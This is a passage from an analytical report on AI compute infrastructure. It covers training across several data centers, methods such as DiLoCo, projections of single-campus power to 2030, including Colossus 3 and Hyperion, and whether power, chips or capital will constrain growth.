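A simulation by Corning, which makes optical fiber, gave a much worse result. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) found that training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 H100 chips would take about 26 times as long with two sites 1,000 km apart as with two sites 0.3 km apart. It recommends distances of 10 to 100 km. But the simulated chips synchronize after every layer, so the delay recurs many times in each training step. The simulation also assumes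 that chips compute at their theoretical peak, which leaves less computing time to overlap with communication. NVIDIA's test is better evidence because it was a real run designed to avoid these delays, though the simulation does show how badly training can slow down if the software isn't designed for distance.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW network

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a much larger system. Its hypothetical network has 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together they have 10 GW of facility power and about 3.7 million GPUs. A 4,800 km ring of fiber joins the sites.

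The analysts imagined training a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them used for each token. The run would last 100 days, with about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. To keep each exchange under a quarter of a second, the links between neighboring sites would need to carry 6,000 Tbps, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Each exchange would then take about 0.22 seconds, so the network would add at most five days to the run.

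| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fiber and installation | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Computer racks | $150 billion |

Epoch's $410 million figure for the network doesn't appear to include the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. If each transceiver handles 800 gigabits per second (Gbps), the ring would need 7,500 at each end of its 23 links, or 345,000 in all. At $5,000 each, which is only a guess, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would still cost less than 1% as much as the data centers and computers.

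The power supply is the weaker part of the plan. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks. A campus that relied on it would have to cut its power use at those times. Many of the 23 plants are also in PJM's region, which is already short of generation for peak periods. Epoch responds that the peaks are brief and that training spread over many sites can shift work between them.

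Epoch concluded that a 10 GW training run across dozens of sites is technically feasible. It still expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because training is simpler at one site. Above about 10 GW, it expects them to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. It therefore thinks trouble getting power at any one site is unlikely to slow AI much.

### Can the sites synchronize less often?

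The alternative to a huge link is to exchange data less often. **DiLoCo**, short for "distributed low-communication", is a family of methods from Google researchers that lets each site train alone for many steps. The basic version repeats this round:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, on its own share of the data.
2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average these changes.
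3. They apply the average to the shared model as if it were a gradient, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the result.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the momentum makes the model much better than averaging the copies alone would. Later versions of the method also divide the model into fragments and exchange them one at a time in the background, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once.

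The table shows what this would save in the trillion-parameter example with 5-second steps. The DiLoCo rows assume each site spreads its transfer evenly over the round.

| Method | Time between full exchanges | Bits per number | Link speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized | 5 seconds | 16 | 100 Tbps |
| DiLoCo, every 24 steps | 2 minutes | 16 | 133 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, every 24 steps, compressed | 2 minutes | 5 | 42 Gbps |
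| DiLoCo, every 1,000 steps | 83 minutes | 16 | 3.2 Gbps |

Exchanging updates every 24 steps reduces the link speed needed by a factor of 750. A factor of 24 comes from sending less data, and the rest from sending it in the background while the chips keep working. The 5-bit figure comes from *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), which simulated four sites exchanging updates over 1,000 km of fiber. On a tiny model with 22,000 parameters, using 5 bits per number raised the final error by only 0.4%. Missing 2% of the exchanges raised it by about 0.8%, which is within the noise. A larger language model tolerated even 1 bit per number early in training, but Reddy did not test 1 bit near the end, when updates may need more precision.

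In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of only 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Google's Gemma 4 models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

The new version also lets sites run at different paces. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that has failed can rejoin later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a system of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. The figure for ordinary training was 58% if it could continue without the failed chips, and 27% if it couldn't. This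 approach could suit campuses with interruptible power, because one site could shut down for a few hours without stopping the others.

However, not waiting for slower sites can harm the model. In a test with a mix of faster and slower chips, a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the program accepted updates from one group of chips at a time. Waiting briefly for more groups brought the score back to 37.0.

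*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) found a larger loss of quality in a small model trained with DiLoCo across three supercomputers. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, communication added only 6% to the training time. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a version trained in one place. The loss may be smaller for big models. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of the field, these methods work better as models grow and in some settings outperform ordinary training.

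Nobody can yet be sure that this holds at the largest scale. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared the method directly with ordinary training on models of at most 9 billion parameters, and the model trained across four regions had 12 billion, about an eightieth of the size of the model in the example. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a related method for models with more than 100 billion parameters. A company with $53 million to spend on fiber would probably prefer synchronized training, which doesn't put the model's quality at risk. DiLoCo makes more sense for sites without dedicated fiber, or for combining chips of different ages.

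DiLoCo could also let volunteers train a model together over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading AI companies this decade.

### What have companies built?

Microsoft has gone furthest in building campuses specifically to work together. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta are 700 miles apart, so a signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them. The AI Wide Area Network connects them over dedicated fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, increasing its total fiber mileage by more than 25% in a year. It plans to connect more Fairwater sites as they open.

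Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training now needs the infrastructure of several data centers. He described training across regions as a problem that "nobody's really run into" yet, because no other company had reached Microsoft's scale. Google's earlier work casts doubt on that claim, at least for training across more than one site.

Microsoft's two announcements from late 2025 describe what the network should make possible, but neither names a model trained across both campuses. The Wisconsin campus was not ready at the time. Microsoft finished its first data center there in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, the two campuses together had about 1 GW of IT power that summer, less than Colossus 2 alone has now.

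**Google** has trained major models across several sites since 2023, when it introduced Gemini. Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, was the first to need more than one data center, according to DCD, a trade publication. Google would not disclose how many locations it used. According to the reference page *multicluster training*, Google grouped its chips into pods of 4,096, each with a complete copy of the model, and kept the pods synchronized. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings. Epoch AI estimates that it used two to four buildings, close together, with a total power of roughly 40 MW. These runs show that training across buildings works for leading models, but not that it works across a continent.

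In April 2026, Vahdat and Lohmeyer announced in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* a network that can join 134,000 of Google's new chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. They said it could also connect 960,000 Nvidia GPUs across sites. Google says it can provide these capacities, but the announcement does not describe a training run of that size.

China's East Data, West Computing program is mainly for sending jobs west that can each run at a single site, which is much easier than training one model across several. The program's 20-millisecond delay limit would also allow synchronized training if the links had enough capacity. But a better network can't make up for a shortage of chips. Even if they were linked, the five large Chinese sites discussed earlier would have less than a quarter of Colossus 2's compute.

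### Which work needs no fast links?

A company can spread much of its other AI work over many sites without special fiber. When a model answers a user, all the chips working on that answer are usually in one building, so only the question and answer have to travel. The delay hardly matters for most uses. Epoch AI calculates that even a data center on the Moon would add only about two seconds. Video games and self-driving cars are exceptions because they need faster responses.

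Generating training data is just as easy to divide. Each site runs its own copy of a model and sends back the text it produces. A billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary 10 Gbps business connection could carry in about three seconds.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The attempts, or rollouts, can run anywhere, but the chips that update the model need fast connections to each other. The rollout sites also need a fresh copy of the parameters from time to time. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with training in one data center and rollouts in another. When every rollout GPU fetched its own copy over the slow link between the two, each waited 7.8 seconds. When only one pair of GPUs used the link and the others copied from them locally, the pair waited 2.5 seconds and the rest hardly waited. Rollouts often last minutes, so waits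 like these would waste little time.

There is no reliable estimate of how much AI compute these three kinds of work use together. Epoch AI expects that much of a 10 GW cluster would generate data and rollouts, but it doesn't estimate the share. It treats conventional training across all the cluster's sites as the worst case. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor share Colossus 2, the largest site, which suggests that its main purpose isn't to run a single giant job.

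### What would a cap on one site limit?

If no site could exceed 2 GW, the cap would limit how many chips could exchange data at the full speed of a local network. This would matter most if a future training method needed constant communication among millions of chips, because a system spread across several sites could not run it well. Companies would also lose the other advantages of building in one place.

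Under the cap, a company could still use more than 2 GW across several sites to serve users, generate data or run many separate experiments. A single training run could probably use more than 2 GW too, if fast fiber joined the sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected most companies to keep training at single sites for another two years, since the biggest sites were growing fast enough. If the trend at the time continued, the largest run in late 2027 would need about 2.5 million H100e, 1.7 times what Colossus 2 has now. A company without such a site could link two or three smaller ones.

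Spreading out also solves only local power problems. It helps when one county has too few transmission lines, a gas plant would exceed its air permit, or a single load would be too large for the grid to lose safely. It doesn't ease a shortage of turbines, transformers or chips, because five 1 GW sites need at least as many of these as one 5 GW site. If all five were in PJM's region, they would also face the same shortage of generation.

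Colossus 2, the largest site, has a small part of the world's AI computing capacity. It has 1.246 GW, or about 8%, of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. The five largest sites together have 28%. These sites' shares of the world total are smaller, because Epoch's database covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If it covers the same share of power, Colossus 2 has just under 4% of the world total, with a plausible range of 2 to 6%.

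## How large could a single site be by 2030?

The largest AI campus at the start of 2030 will probably have between 2.5 and 5 GW of IT power, two to four times as much as Colossus 2 has now. If the largest site's IT power kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach 16 GW by then. Most of the buildings that will open in 2029 don't exist yet, so any estimate has to combine past growth with announcements, permits and construction times.

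### The power trend and the compute trend

Epoch AI listed every occasion since mid-2024 on which a site passed the previous record for IT power:

| Date | Site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
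| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |

Epoch's analysts fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values, which assumes that the record grows by the same percentage each year. The fitted growth rate is 2.3-fold a year, or a doubling every 10 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. The fit uses only six points, and New Carlisle broke its own record twice. The dates and power figures are also estimates. When Epoch varied them at random 10,000 times, most of the growth rates fell between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold a year.

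Epoch AI applied the same method to computing capacity. Its ten records rise from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. Prometheus set the last record, but Epoch has since lowered its estimate for that site. This probably changes the trend little, because Colossus 2 passed a million H100e soon afterwards.

Compute has grown faster than power because chips have improved. The record-holders' compute grew 3.3-fold a year and their power 2.3-fold, so their compute per watt rose by about 43% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. SpaceXAI's sites improved a little more slowly, by about a third a year, from about 720 H100e per megawatt at Colossus 1 in February 2025 to 1,180 at Colossus 2 now.

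### Where the power trend leads

There are 37 months between the end of November 2026 and the start of 2030. Starting from Colossus 2's present capacity, a doubling every 10 months gives:

1.25 GW × 2<sup>37/10</sup> ≈ 16 GW

The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Basis | Doubling time | Largest site, January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast end of Epoch's interval | 8 months | 31 GW |
| Epoch's central estimate | 10 months | 16 GW |
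| Slow end of Epoch's interval | 13 months | 9 GW |
| Growth since 2019 | 14.3 months | 7.5 GW |
| Growth if Epoch's projections for 2027 and 2028 are right | 20 months | 4.5 GW |

The fourth row starts from Summit, a US government supercomputer that held the record in January 2019 with 13 MW, according to Epoch AI. Growth was slower over those eight years than over the past two, which include the start of the AI investment boom.

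A 16 GW site would have slightly more IT power than all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks today combined, which total 15.7 GW. At a PUE of 1.2, it would need about 19 GW of supply, equal to Epoch AI's figure for the peak demand of the Netherlands. It would cost about $600 billion at Epoch's standard rate, compared with a budget of $500 billion for the whole Stargate program, which has more than 9 GW planned at seven US sites.

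The compute trend gives a similarly extreme result, about 58 million H100e on one site in January 2030. That is two and a half times what Nvidia will make in 2026. Nvidia's output is growing quickly, but Epoch's forecasts imply that the site would need more than half of what the company makes in 2028.

### Has growth slowed, or have the next sites not started?

The power trend reaches 4.2 to 4.7 GW in mid-2028, depending on the exact date and on whether the line starts from Colossus 2 or from Epoch's fit. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site under construction for that date, is projected to have 2.3 GW of IT power, about half the trend value. The compute trend reaches 8 to 10 million H100e at that point, and the site should have about 4.5 million.

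Epoch fitted one line to the past records and another to the five sites it expected to set future records. The second line rose by a factor of only 1.5 a year. Epoch calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, partly because all five sites would fit the slower growth rates from its simulations.

The shortfall could also arise because Epoch AI leaves out planned sites until construction starts. The developers of New Carlisle and Colossus 2 began clearing land about 16 months before each site first took the power record, so a list made 18 months before either record would have missed the site that set it. Epoch published its power analysis in September 2026, 20 months before the date it projects for Fairwater Wisconsin, so the analysis could have left out a faster project.

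That explanation is weakening as 2028 approaches. A new site would now have about 18 months to reach more than 4 GW, and Colossus 2 took almost 16 months to reach 1 GW of facility power. An existing site could expand, but the largest projects have been shrinking or falling behind schedule. In September, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 1,676 MW of IT power at the start of 2028. By late November, the projection was 1,117 MW at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 GW of facility power in Wisconsin by late 2027. The current projection implies 2.7 to 3.2 GW, about half a year later.

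Hyperion's delay also undermines the more optimistic compute forecast. In June 2026, Epoch expected single-site compute to return to its trend around the start of 2028, when Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100e and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 3.5 million. Cedar Rapids could still reach 3.5 million by then, but it was not among the five largest planned sites by power in Epoch's November ranking.

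A slowdown through 2028 therefore looks likely. The evidence about 2030 is much weaker, because a company that builds as fast as SpaceXAI could start a site in 2028 and have a gigawatt running before the decade ends.

### Which companies have announced more than 4 GW?

The table shows the three best-documented plans above 4 GW.

| | Colossus 3 | Hyperion | UAE–US AI campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Cochise County, Arizona | Richland Parish, Louisiana | Abu Dhabi |
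| Announced size | Up to 6 GW of facility power | 5 GW of IT power | 5 GW |
| Power source | Two local cooperatives, possibly with gas turbines at first | Ten new gas plants and the grid | Nuclear, solar and gas |
| Approvals | County vote due on 9 December 2026; state approvals needed | Three gas plants approved in August 2025; seven more proposed in March 2026 | US and UAE presidents attended the launch in May 2025 |
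| Customer | SpaceX | Meta | OpenAI for the first gigawatt; other US companies |
| Status | Proposed | Under construction, with nothing operating | First phase under construction; 5 GW planned for 2030 |

The Emirati company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus on 10 square miles. In June, Epoch expected the campus's first phase to have 250,000 H100e by this month and 2 million by the start of 2028. War in Iran has added a risk that the American projects don't face. In April 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI wrote that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

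Other plans of this size have been much vaguer. Early in 2025, reporters heard that Meta was considering a $200 billion campus of 5 to 7 GW, which Epoch classed as unlikely. Meta's Hyperion campus has since grown from a planned 2 GW to 5 GW, so the company may have got a campus of that size by expanding an existing project.

Most announced sites will probably not reach their planned size. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects half of all proposed data centers above 100 MW to be built, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. At those rates, each of the three plans in the table would have a one-in-four chance of reaching full size, and there would be about a 58% chance that at least one does. The odds by 2030 must be lower, because these plans are at least 40 times larger than Uptime's threshold and its estimate has no deadline.

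### Colossus 3

On 30 October 2026, Tombstone Resources, a SpaceX subsidiary, applied to Cochise County for permission to build on 747 acres near Willcox, in southeastern Arizona. County planners support the project, described as a $50 billion data center in *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026). The county's Planning and Zoning Commission is due to vote on 9 December, and its decision will be final unless someone appeals to the Board of Supervisors.

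The planners attached 13 conditions (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). SpaceX could build around the clock, but it couldn't use groundwater for cooling. It would build the campus in four stages. Before each one, it would need letters from two electricity cooperatives stating how much power was available and which state approvals were still missing. No stage could connect until the cooperatives confirmed its power supply. The county says it isn't judging whether the grid can handle the load.

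A yes vote would therefore let SpaceX start building but would not guarantee it 6 GW. The state's utility regulator, the Arizona Corporation Commission, must also approve the power supply agreements, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The radio station KJZZ reported that the campus would use gas turbines until the cooperative that generates the area's electricity could provide the full amount. SpaceX has not confirmed this, and the turbines would also need air permits.

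The county received more than 1,000 public comments, which the planners called "overwhelmingly opposed". Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the commission to wait until state and federal agencies had finished their reviews. SpaceX asked it to vote on schedule, and three state legislators from the area supported the company.

The announced figures leave some doubt about how large the campus will be. SpaceX plans to cool it without evaporating groundwater, so a peak PUE of 1.4 is a reasonable guess. At that PUE, 6 GW of facility power would support about 4.3 GW of IT power. Computers and buildings on that scale would cost $163 billion at Epoch's rate, more than three times the announced $50 billion. But the announced sum is close to the cost of the buildings and utility works alone, as with Meta's announcement for Hyperion.

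The site is also unusually small for 6 GW. It would have about 125 acres per gigawatt of facility power, compared with about 740 at Abilene. At full power it would give off nearly 2,000 watts of heat per square meter of land, about twice the strength of midday sunlight, so some coolers could draw in hot air from others. SpaceX owns or is buying 1,351 acres, and the conditions would let county staff add land to the project without another vote. Even with all 1,351 acres, the site would have only 225 acres per gigawatt.

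**Could Colossus 3 be finished by 2030?** Between October 2025 and November 2026, Colossus 2 added about 75 MW of IT power a month. Suppose SpaceX clears the Arizona site for Colossus 3 in January 2027, starts the first 240 MW of computers eight months later, as it did in Memphis, and then adds power at the same rate as Colossus 2. Colossus 3 would have about 2.3 GW of IT power at the start of 2030. Reaching 4.3 GW by then would require adding about 145 MW a month, almost twice that rate. SpaceX will also have to supply other projects. Giella (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* that the company plans to spend more than $74 billion on Colossus 3 and a campus in Brownsville, Texas, which would generate its own electricity.

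### Has one industrial site ever used this much power?

A few factories already use more electricity than any AI campus. Making a ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, because the smelter runs a large electric current through molten salt to separate the metal from oxygen. The Alba smelter in Bahrain, one of the largest in the world, makes about 1.6 million tons a year, which requires an average of 2.6 GW, mostly from its own gas-fired plants. Colossus 2 would average 1 to 1.4 GW if it ran at the usual 60 to 80% of its capacity.

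The United States built loads of this size quickly during the Cold War. To make fuel for reactors and bombs, the government enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers, which used a lot of electricity. A group of utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation in 1952 to supply an enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. They built two coal-fired power stations with a combined capacity of about 2.4 GW, and both were generating by 1955. Another enrichment plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, could draw about 3 GW.

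Compared with these examples, a 2 or 3 GW campus looks like an ordinary engineering project. However, the enrichment plants had the federal government as a customer and were not subject to today's air pollution laws. Smelters and enrichment plants also use power much more steadily than AI training does.

No existing power station produces enough on average to supply a 16 GW campus. The largest in the US has a capacity of about 7 GW (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The largest in the world, China's Three Gorges Dam, has a capacity of 22.5 GW, but its average output is about 11 GW, less than the campus would typically use. But Meta plans to supply Hyperion from ten separate gas plants, so Ostrovsky seems too strict in treating the size of power stations as a limit on the size of data centers.

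### How have earlier forecasts done?

In June 2024, when the largest AI sites had well under 300 MW, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the largest training cluster in 2026 would have the equivalent of a million H100s and use 1 GW. His prediction was close, at least for the size of a site. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and 1.25 GW of IT power, though several companies share it.

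Aschenbrenner's later figures, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, now look far too high. He expected compute to grow tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year, almost exactly the rate Epoch has since measured. But he assumed the power needed for each H100e would stay constant. With the chips Epoch expects at Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028, his 10 million H100e would need about 5 GW instead of 10.

Other forecasters were more cautious. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), forecast campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, based partly on plans that companies had already discussed. *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, a RAND report by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim (2025), extrapolated the growth of training compute and estimated that one training run could need 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. Later in 2025, Human Progress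 quoted an Epoch forecast of 9 GW for the largest AI supercomputer in 2030, assuming that power kept doubling every year.

Epoch and EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, jointly forecast that training a leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030 (Modern Power Systems, *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*).

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
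|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 1 GW in 2026 | Correct for a site |
| Aschenbrenner | 10 GW in 2028 | Largest site projected for mid-2028 has 2.3 GW |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | Already above the bottom of the range |
| Pilz and colleagues | 1 GW by 2028 | Reached two years early |
| Pilz and colleagues | 8 GW by 2030 | Needs a doubling about every 14 months |
| Human Progress, quoting Epoch | 9 GW in 2030 | Needs a doubling every 13 months |
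| Epoch and EPRI | Over 4 GW by 2030 | Possible at one site, easier across several |

Three of these forecasts are about training runs, so they could come true even if no single site grew that large, because a run could be spread over several campuses. The cautious range from 2024 has held up best for campuses. It accounts for what companies could build as well as how much compute they would want, which probably kept it from extending a steep trend too far.

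IFP, an American think tank, concluded that the United States would probably need 5 GW clusters within five years to stay at the forefront of AI. Developers have since announced sites of that size, but none has reached half that capacity.

### Is power a ceiling or a price?

Some analysts think scarce power will cap AI growth, while others think it will only make electricity more expensive. Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI defended the second view in December 2025, in *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?*. Electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost, they argued, so companies can afford to pay much more for it. At high enough prices, gas turbines, solar panels with batteries and other expensive sources become worthwhile.

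A rough calculation for a campus with 1 GW of facility power supports the first step of this argument. Suppose the computers last five years and the buildings 15, the campus draws 700 MW on average, and electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly costs, leaving out interest and staff, are:

- Computers: $22 billion ÷ 5 = $4.4 billion
- Buildings and utility works: $10 billion ÷ 15 ≈ $0.7 billion
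- Electricity: 700 MW × 8,760 hours × $90 per MWh ≈ $0.55 billion

Electricity is about a tenth of the cost of computing, so doubling its price would raise that cost by about 10%. The owner of a profitable AI service would probably accept that. Ostrovsky repeated the argument in July 2026, citing Colossus 1 as evidence that companies can get power quickly when they are willing to pay for it.

The main reply is that developers are short of time rather than money. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the wait for electricity matters far more to developers than its price. It says that large cloud companies can't get enough power for the chips they already have. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* calls the debate over gas, nuclear and solar power a distraction, because connecting to the grid is the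 harder problem.

Ho and colleagues expect companies to pay for a faster source of power, so long waits don't refute them. SpaceXAI did this in Memphis, and other companies have since ordered their own on-site plants. But SemiAnalysis warns that getting from an order to a working power plant is still slow and risky.

**Equipment and permits.** Higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but this takes years, and until then companies bid against one another for the same machines. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own. The same article mentions a gas pipeline with no capacity left. Money helps even less with permits. Oracle and OpenAI could easily afford a pipeline for their New Mexico campus, but they couldn't buy permission to lay it across state land.

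The argument that power is a matter of price is therefore stronger for the whole country than for one campus. If the United States needs another 5 GW for AI, developers can look for it in hundreds of counties and take the cheapest or fastest offers. A company that wants to add 5 GW at an existing site depends on the pipelines, transmission lines and air quality there, and on whether the grid can withstand suddenly losing so much load. It can often get the same computing power sooner by starting a second site. Ostrovsky similarly expects developers to link several data centers when one can't grow further. If he is right, high spending on power will produce more large sites, but not necessarily a 16 GW one.

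A 16 GW site also looks out of proportion to national forecasts. Epoch and EPRI expected US AI data centers to need more than 50 GW in total by 2030, and Ostrovsky's extrapolation gives 100 GW. A site with 19 GW of facility power would take between a fifth and two-fifths of the national total. Its owner would have no obvious reason to concentrate that much of the country's AI in one place if fiber can connect smaller campuses.

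### Could chips or money run out first?

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while CSIS claims that companies already own more chips than they can power. These claims are in tension, but chips and power can both be scarce at once, as with the unpowered tents at Prometheus and the nearly empty building at Abilene.

Chip supply looks like a weaker limit than power for a single large American site. If chips keep improving by about 40% a year, a campus with 5 GW of IT power would hold around 17 million H100e in early 2030. That is three-quarters of Nvidia's output in 2026 but perhaps a sixth of its output in 2028. A rich customer that ordered early could probably get that many over two or three years. This doesn't hold for Chinese companies, which can't buy Nvidia's best chips at any scale.

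Estimates of the cost of such a campus have risen sharply. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, written when the H100 was the most advanced AI chip, considered a figure as low as $25 billion for 5 GW. It concluded that any of the big technology companies could pay for one by devoting half of its capital spending to it. At Epoch's current rate, 5 GW would cost $60 billion without computers and $190 billion with them.

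Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so $190 billion would cover almost five years at that rate. But its spending has been quadrupling each year, and renting lets an AI company spread the cost over the life of a contract. In an August 2026 case study listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Campbell Hutcheson judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of AI compute.

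Data center owners have less room to keep increasing their spending. In June, Epoch found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep building at the same rate. Lenders will want a site to have customers before they finance it, and building a campus in stages lets them stop lending after the first gigawatt if the customers don't appear.
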